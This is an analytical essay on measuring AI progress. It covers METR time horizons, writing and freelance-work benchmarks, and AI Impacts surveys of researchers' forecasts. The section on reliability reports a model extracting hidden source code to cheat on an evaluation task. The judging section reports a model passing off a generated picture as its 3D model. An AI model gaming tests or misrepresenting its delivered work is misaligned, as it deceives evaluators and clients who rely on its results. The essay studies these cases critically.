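The run cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. That estimate comes from one person whose employer sells the model, but outsiders can check that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. By July the team had found and fixed 19 things the translation had broken.

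Few projects of this size are so well suited to AI. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could catch most mistakes automatically. The supervisor also knew the code better than anyone. The port is strong evidence that copies of a general-purpose model can carry out a very large, well-specified job. It is much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun or ported a program with few tests.

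### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons by the length of individual tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same definition, Claude would not have a three-year time horizon just because it did three engineers' work for a year. Much of the Bun port likewise consisted of separate files that different copies of Claude could translate at the same time.

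METR calculates a model's time horizon like this:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that software can score automatically. Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 228 of them.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
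3. An agent built on the model attempts each task, usually six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

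where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Codex's results on HumanEval varied in a similar way, with some problems easy for it and others nearly impossible.

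The people in the comparison are also new to each task, like a freelancer on their first day. Someone who already knows a project would finish many of the tasks sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From minutes to hours

The first four values in this table come from the January 2026 release of the new suite, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models. The next three come from METR's data file as of October, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

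| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h |
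| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond the reliable range |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January values aren't perfectly comparable with the later ones. The correction seems small next to the trend. For example, it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

The upper end is a bigger problem. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model solves most of the long tasks, the curve gives very little indication of where its success rate drops to 50%.

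How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The new suite gives much shorter times for recent years:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
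| Since 2019 (with older estimates for early models) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

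In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

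This probably makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was, because the leading models were passing through that easy stretch. It can't explain the later growth from an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, because Fithian's curve in that range is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

### Reliability and cheating

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that people hand over without checking. METR also calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve, which Metavert lists at about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose only 6%.

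This isn't enough to conclude that reliability has stalled, since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 27 to 170 minutes and the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run. But it shows that a headline figure of 12 hours is a poor guide to dependable work. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, though this is an illustration rather than a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few faulty ones.

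A newer problem is that models cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
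|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | More than 270 h | Far beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI shared. The 270-hour value mostly reflects a scoring decision, so plotting it on a chart would have misleadingly suggested an enormous leap.

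METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

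This pattern is plausible given how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Software can also check the results of METR's older tasks and the Bun port, so progress on them is a poor guide to progress on work whose quality only becomes clear months later.

### Coding ability and what developers produce

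Studies of working developers show smaller and less consistent gains than the benchmarks. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to the web summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Those models had time horizons of roughly an hour or two, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It shows that a model can do well on self-contained tasks and still slow down a user working on a project they know well.

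Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. He compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use within their own companies. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, which are easy to score. METR's findings support this, since agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running tests.

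Data on real use is also biased, because people tend to give a better model harder and vaguer jobs. Its success rate on tasks of a given length can therefore stay flat while its ability rises. I expect the true rate of improvement to lie between the two charts.

Developers' own impressions can be much more optimistic. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that its models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed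 up a whole company as much. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public report, so readers can't check much of the estimate.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside the AI companies in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. If coding makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and becomes *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output grows by a factor of

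$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

An increase of 180% means *k* is 2.8. If coding is a third of the work, output then rises by 27%, close to the 30% in the study. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 50%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users. The one-third share is illustrative, and some of the extra code may have been less valuable. But a forecaster who expects releases to grow as fast as coding activity is assuming that AI will speed up the rest of the work too.

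## Writing

It is hard to tell when language models got better at writing, even though producing text is the first thing they learn to do. Software can score a game or run tests on a program, but no comparable test exists for an essay. Researchers usually have to ask readers how well a model writes, and readers often disagree.

### From the next word to a whole letter

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability it gives to a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of these predictions:

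$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model so that real text gets a higher probability. To write, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-word essay takes several hundred of these rounds.

One model can write in many forms because its training text contains many forms. Predicting the last line of a complaint letter, for example, depends on knowing how letters are written and what the complaint is about. OpenAI got its 2019 model GPT-2 to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) at the end, because people on the web often write a summary after that abbreviation.

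A model trained only in this way continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests. If someone types "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", it may continue with more items for a list of writing exercises. In early 2022, OpenAI described a remedy called InstructGPT:

1. People wrote good responses to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several responses to each request, and people ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses people preferred.
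3. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The reward model turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead in the reward model's score means a 73% chance that a rater will prefer that response. After training with these scores, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced responses that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have stored more knowledge than GPT-3, so the gain came mostly from making better use of what it had already learned. The training also shifted the model's responses toward what OpenAI's hired raters liked.

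### What each GPT model could write

GPT-2 could write several paragraphs that stayed roughly on topic. In OpenAI's best-known sample, it continued a made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes with fluent quotations from a scientist, but it also described the unicorns as "four-horned". OpenAI picked this sample from ten attempts. GPT-2's summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences chosen at random from the original article.

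GPT-3 (2020) could write a short news article that most readers couldn't identify as machine-written. OpenAI took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news site and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 people in the United States then read a mixture of these and the real articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For articles by the smallest version of GPT-3, readers were right 76% of the time, and for those by a deliberately bad model, 86%. Only 12% recognized GPT-3's article about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written.

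The test shows that GPT-3's short articles looked normal, which is a lower standard than being good or true. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headlines, so it invented the details. OpenAI also reported that GPT-3's longer texts tended to repeat or contradict themselves.

ChatGPT (November 2022) combined a successor of GPT-3 with instruction training and a chat window, so people could ask for a letter and then ask for changes. In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The experiment measured how people wrote with the model, and many of them submitted its text with few changes.

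GPT-4 (March 2023) could handle much longer documents, up to about 25,000 words in one version. OpenAI's exam results suggest that its writing had improved less than its reading. On the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the verbal section but only about the 54th in writing, the same as its predecessor GPT-3.5. It scored 2 out of 5 on a school exam in English literature.

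### Fiction in front of two kinds of reader

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is one of the most careful comparisons of literary writing by people and AI models. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

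In a second condition, the team further trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author except the passages that the writers and models had to recreate.

Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose one. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The team reports odds ratios, such as 0.13 for the quality of the prompted models' writing in the eyes of trained writers, and describes this as a roughly eightfold preference for human text. This is easy to misread. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that went to AI, it equals

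$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained writers chose the AI passage 27% of the time, so they preferred the human passage by a little less than three to one. Converting all the results in this way gives the share of choices that went to AI:

| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
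| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' writing, partly, it seems, because trained writers notice and dislike the habits of AI prose. The more confidently a detection program classified a passage as AI-generated, the less often trained writers chose it, while general readers' choices hardly changed. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the trained writers. Phrases that other readers find pleasant may seem stale to someone who reads manuscripts all year. Instruction training could widen the gap, since it rewards text that hired raters like.

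General readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The 57% is therefore an average over very different tastes. The trained writers come from similar programmes and may have learned the same preferences there, so their higher agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

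Training on an author's books largely removed the signs of AI writing. The detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The models that won over the trained writers were narrow systems, each trained to write like one person. They had also learned from the author's complete works, while the human writers were given 20 excerpts. Short imitations are weak evidence of how well a model would write original stories or novels, where a writer has to sustain a plot.

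The models in this study date from 2024, so newer ones may do better without special training. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 readers took a blind quiz in the New York Times in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI text. With so many readers, chance can't explain the result, but a different selection of passages might have changed it.

### Measuring what a text does

Researchers can also measure a text's effect on readers instead of asking whether they like it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat by text with a partner who argued for a position on British policy, without telling them whether the partner was a person or a model. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the team compared the change with that of people who had chatted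 about something neutral.

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional fundraisers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying its replies, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still clearly below the AI.

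The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So the study is strong evidence that AI persuades better in a text chat, but much weaker evidence that it writes better sentences. The chat software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which probably made the debaters less persuasive.

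AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

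### Reports, spreadsheets and freelance projects

Most writing at work is part of a larger product, such as a report with a spreadsheet attached. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark for this kind of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work they had done. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

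At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so the ranking depends partly on how much graders value appearance. The comparisons may not have been fully blind, because some models have recognizable styles, such as the frequent long dashes in the work of OpenAI's models.

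*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

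| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals for the benchmark | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text and office files | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

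Late 2025 models were nearly as good as professionals according to one benchmark and nearly useless according to the other, so a headline about either launch score alone would have been misleading.

The type of output probably explains most of the gap. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text. The few successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, since they included writing reports and coding interactive charts, though they also included some audio and image work. Many of the failures had nothing to do with prose, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

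Brand and Burnham also mention that the projects are longer, but this looks like a weaker explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, success rates on the index don't fall as projects take people longer. A model may produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so they can't easily be extended from coding to freelance work in general.

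The early harness also held the models back by giving each agent only one hour and little relevant software. The 2026 version allows up to 24 hours, includes more than 30 professional applications and adds a second agent that critiques the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the new harness, so Fable 5's 7.5-point lead is better evidence of progress between models, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

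Even a model that scored high on either benchmark would be untested on much of what professionals do. Both benchmarks give the model all the necessary information at the start and don't let it ask the client questions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context.

A research paper is a harder case, because good prose and working code are worth little if the paper doesn't answer its question. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving them the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the submissions graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

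Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But they know the problem far better than an ordinary reviewer would, and a paper that merely looks finished is less likely to impress them. The result also matches METR's finding that models do much worse when a task requires judgement.

### How the judge changes the date

The date on which AI reaches a milestone in writing can depend on who judges the writing. In a game, by contrast, the server's log records whether the dragon died, and tests for code can be faulty, but anyone can rerun them and get the same answer. Suppose a forecast asked when a general-purpose model would write literary passages better than trained writers do. The models of 2024 had already done so when general readers were the judges, but the same models clearly failed when trained writers were.

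How ties are counted also matters. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% of GDPval comparisons and tied another 21%. A forecast that a model would "match professionals at least 70% of the time" would have been right if ties count, but 20 points too high if they don't.

Using a model as the judge would be much cheaper, but it can give the wrong answer. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with the overall human pass rate on earlier models. On newer models, it was far too generous:

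| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current models are poor at using that kind of software.

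An error of this size can shift a date by months. The best human-judged score on the index rose by about 13 points in roughly eight months, or 1.7 points a month. At that pace, the automated judge's extra 11.6 points for GPT-5.5 equal about seven months of progress. The automated judge's score for GPT-5.5 was higher than the score human judges later gave Fable 5.

Gradual progress makes the choice of judge more important, because scores stay near any threshold for longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. The evaluations showed that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. The study covered tasks that language models could plausibly do, so the finding may not extend to multimedia projects.

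High agreement among human judges does not always make a date reliable either. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94% of the time at launch, but almost everything they saw was unacceptable. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. GDPval's graders, who had many closer calls to make, agreed 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on their own benchmark to fall as AI work becomes more complex, so judges could disagree most just as models approach the professional standard. A forecast about essays or novels therefore has to specify who will judge them, and preferably how many must agree.

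## What AI researchers expected, task by task

The most detailed record of what AI researchers expected comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 her team has asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and when they will be able to do every task. Many of the predicted dates have passed. But two people who graded the same answers described the results quite differently, and small changes in the questions' wording moved some forecasts by decades.

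### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe the first survey, which ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now called NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Three more surveys followed:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
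| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

Scott Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that grades the forecasts, that the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions word for word. Only 45 people took part in both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey. The response rate for that survey comes from a reader's comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and is consistent with the roughly 20,000 invitations mentioned in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

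AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were 21 months old. On its website, AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the 2023 survey had far more respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

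A low response rate matters if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently. In 2016 the team compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1, but seniority didn't predict their forecasts. Nobody can check in the same way whether the two groups held different opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed that AI threatens humanity's existence. The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

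### From an answer to a date

Each question about timing came in two forms. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 25 and 50 years. AI Impacts calls these the "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years" framings.

The form of the question affected forecasts in the 2016 survey. For an image classification task, people asked to name the year with an even chance said 2020, while people asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%. These answers are inconsistent, because a group that sees an even chance by 2020 should see a better than even chance by 2026. For AI that can do everything, the 2016 paper's regression implies that people who named years expected a wait about 29% shorter than people who named chances.

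Grace and colleagues combined the answers like this:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. The curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), gives that person's probability that the event will have happened within *t* years.
2. They averaged the curves of all *N* people, whichever form of the question each had received:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

3. They reported the year in which the average reaches 50%.

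Someone who answers 5%, 15% and 30% for the next 10, 25 and 50 years hasn't given a year by which the chance reaches 50%, so that date depends on how the fitted curve continues after year 50. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls. These can change the result a lot. For the automation of every job, the 2016 paper gives 122 years from the averaged curves but 100 years as the median answer, which presumably covers only the people who named years.

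### Ten milestones

The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones but showed each respondent only some of them, so as few as 24 people answered a given question. The table shows ten milestones that involve games, coding or writing. The first column of dates combines both forms of the question, as the 2016 paper does. The next two columns give Alexander's medians, which seem to come only from people who named years. His grading stops in 2023.

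| Milestone | 2016, both forms | 2016, years only | 2022, years only | When arguably met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | Disputed: 2019, or not by 2023 |
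| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed: 2020, or not by 2023 |
| Play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" like a novice, after under ten minutes of play | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Disputed: partly, in 2025–2026 |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman" | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | Disputed: 2022 |
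| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021, with a dispute over the conditions |
| Write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2022 or 2023, depending on the detector |
| Answer open-ended factual questions "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed: 2022 |
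| Write a novel or short story that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |

The median forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would write a bestseller in about seven years, or roughly 2030, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). That is at least 16 years earlier than researchers expected in 2016. For a song that listeners can't tell from a particular artist's new work, the 2023 median was about four years away, close to the forecasts of 2026 and 2027 in the earlier surveys.

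The game milestones are often hard to grade. AlphaStar beat almost all ranked StarCraft II players, but Alexander counts that milestone as unmet because it requires beating the best. He also counts the Atari milestone as unmet, but his version requires beating the best human players, while the survey asked only about professional game testers. The system that succeeded across 57 Atari games in 2020 arguably met the survey's lower standard about five years ahead of the forecasts, unless "all Atari games" means the entire catalogue.

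It is harder to tell whether AI can play an unfamiliar game as well as a novice. SIMA 2 came close to human newcomers in some new games and GPT-6 Astra outdid them in others, but nobody chose those games at random, and Astra's didn't advance until the player moved. A fair test would draw games at random from all computer games, including fast ones, and limit play to ten minutes.

The grading was more generous for the language milestones. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT could answer factual questions better than an expert in 2022, although under the survey's wording the system should find its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT couldn't do at launch. The judges also decided that ChatGPT could explain a machine's moves in a game. It certainly couldn't have given a true account of why AlphaGo chose a particular move, but the milestone requires only an explanation that feels complete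 to a layman.

The Python milestone requires the system to write quicksort given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists going through quicksort, a condition that summaries usually leave out. OpenAI's Codex could write such code in 2021, but it had learned from public code that contains many copies of quicksort. Whether this counts depends on whether "only" applies just to the prompt or also to the training data. For the essay milestone, ChatGPT's work in late 2022 would probably have passed an ordinary plagiarism detector, which looks for copied passages, but it might not have passed a program that looks for AI-written text.

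Alexander's tables are inconsistent on two milestones outside this list. He marks transcribing accented speech and generating video from a new angle as done in the table for 2016, but as not done in the table for 2022.

### How the 2016 forecasts could be both accurate and skewed

Alexander concludes that the 2016 researchers got the overall pace "just right". He counts six milestones they expected too early and six they expected too late. The dates in his table give a slightly different count. Six milestones arrived early, two in the forecast year, and three up to a year late, while five were overdue.

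Counting early and late arrivals isn't quite fair, though, because by 2023 a forecast for 2026 could have proved too late but not yet too early. It is better to ask how many milestones should have happened by 2023. The researchers gave 11 milestones at least an even chance of happening by then, and five had happened. They gave the other 21 less than an even chance, and six had happened. Sensible forecasts would produce about these numbers, so the results support Alexander's view.

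In *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra also calls the researchers surveyed in 2016 reasonably well-calibrated, but finds that they expected progress too soon in games and robotics and too late in language and programming. For example, AI could write Python code three to five years earlier than they expected, while in 2023 robots still couldn't fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee.

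Both assessments can be right because errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster who is four years too late on five language tasks and four years too early on five robotics tasks has an average error of zero. They could still predict roughly how many of the ten tasks AI will have managed by a given year, but not which ones. The 2016 median forecasts were 5.6 years for folding laundry and 8.2 years for writing simple Python code. That order was wrong, and it would have misled a clothing shop and a software company that planned around these dates.

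Cotra's pattern is more convincing for robotics and code than for games. If AlphaStar and the 2020 Atari system count, AI reached the StarCraft and Atari milestones earlier than the researchers' combined forecasts, and it reached the poker milestone on time. Angry Birds was still late, and so was beating human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Phone banking, largely a language task, was overdue too. Grading probably explains some of the difference between games and language, because "the best human players" is a much stricter standard than "good answers".

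How accurate the 2016 forecasts look also depends on how the question was asked. Alexander's most striking example is the history essay, which researchers who named years expected in 2023, the year he says AI managed it. The combined median was 2026, about three years too late. For Python code, the combined median of 2024 was more accurate than the 2026 date from those who named years, so neither figure is always better.

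### Why the 2022 survey looks so much worse

When Alexander applied the same method to the 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones had happened earlier than expected and none later. This imbalance was partly inevitable, because he checked in 2023 and the earliest median forecast was 2024, so no milestone could be late yet. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did, which is much harder to excuse.

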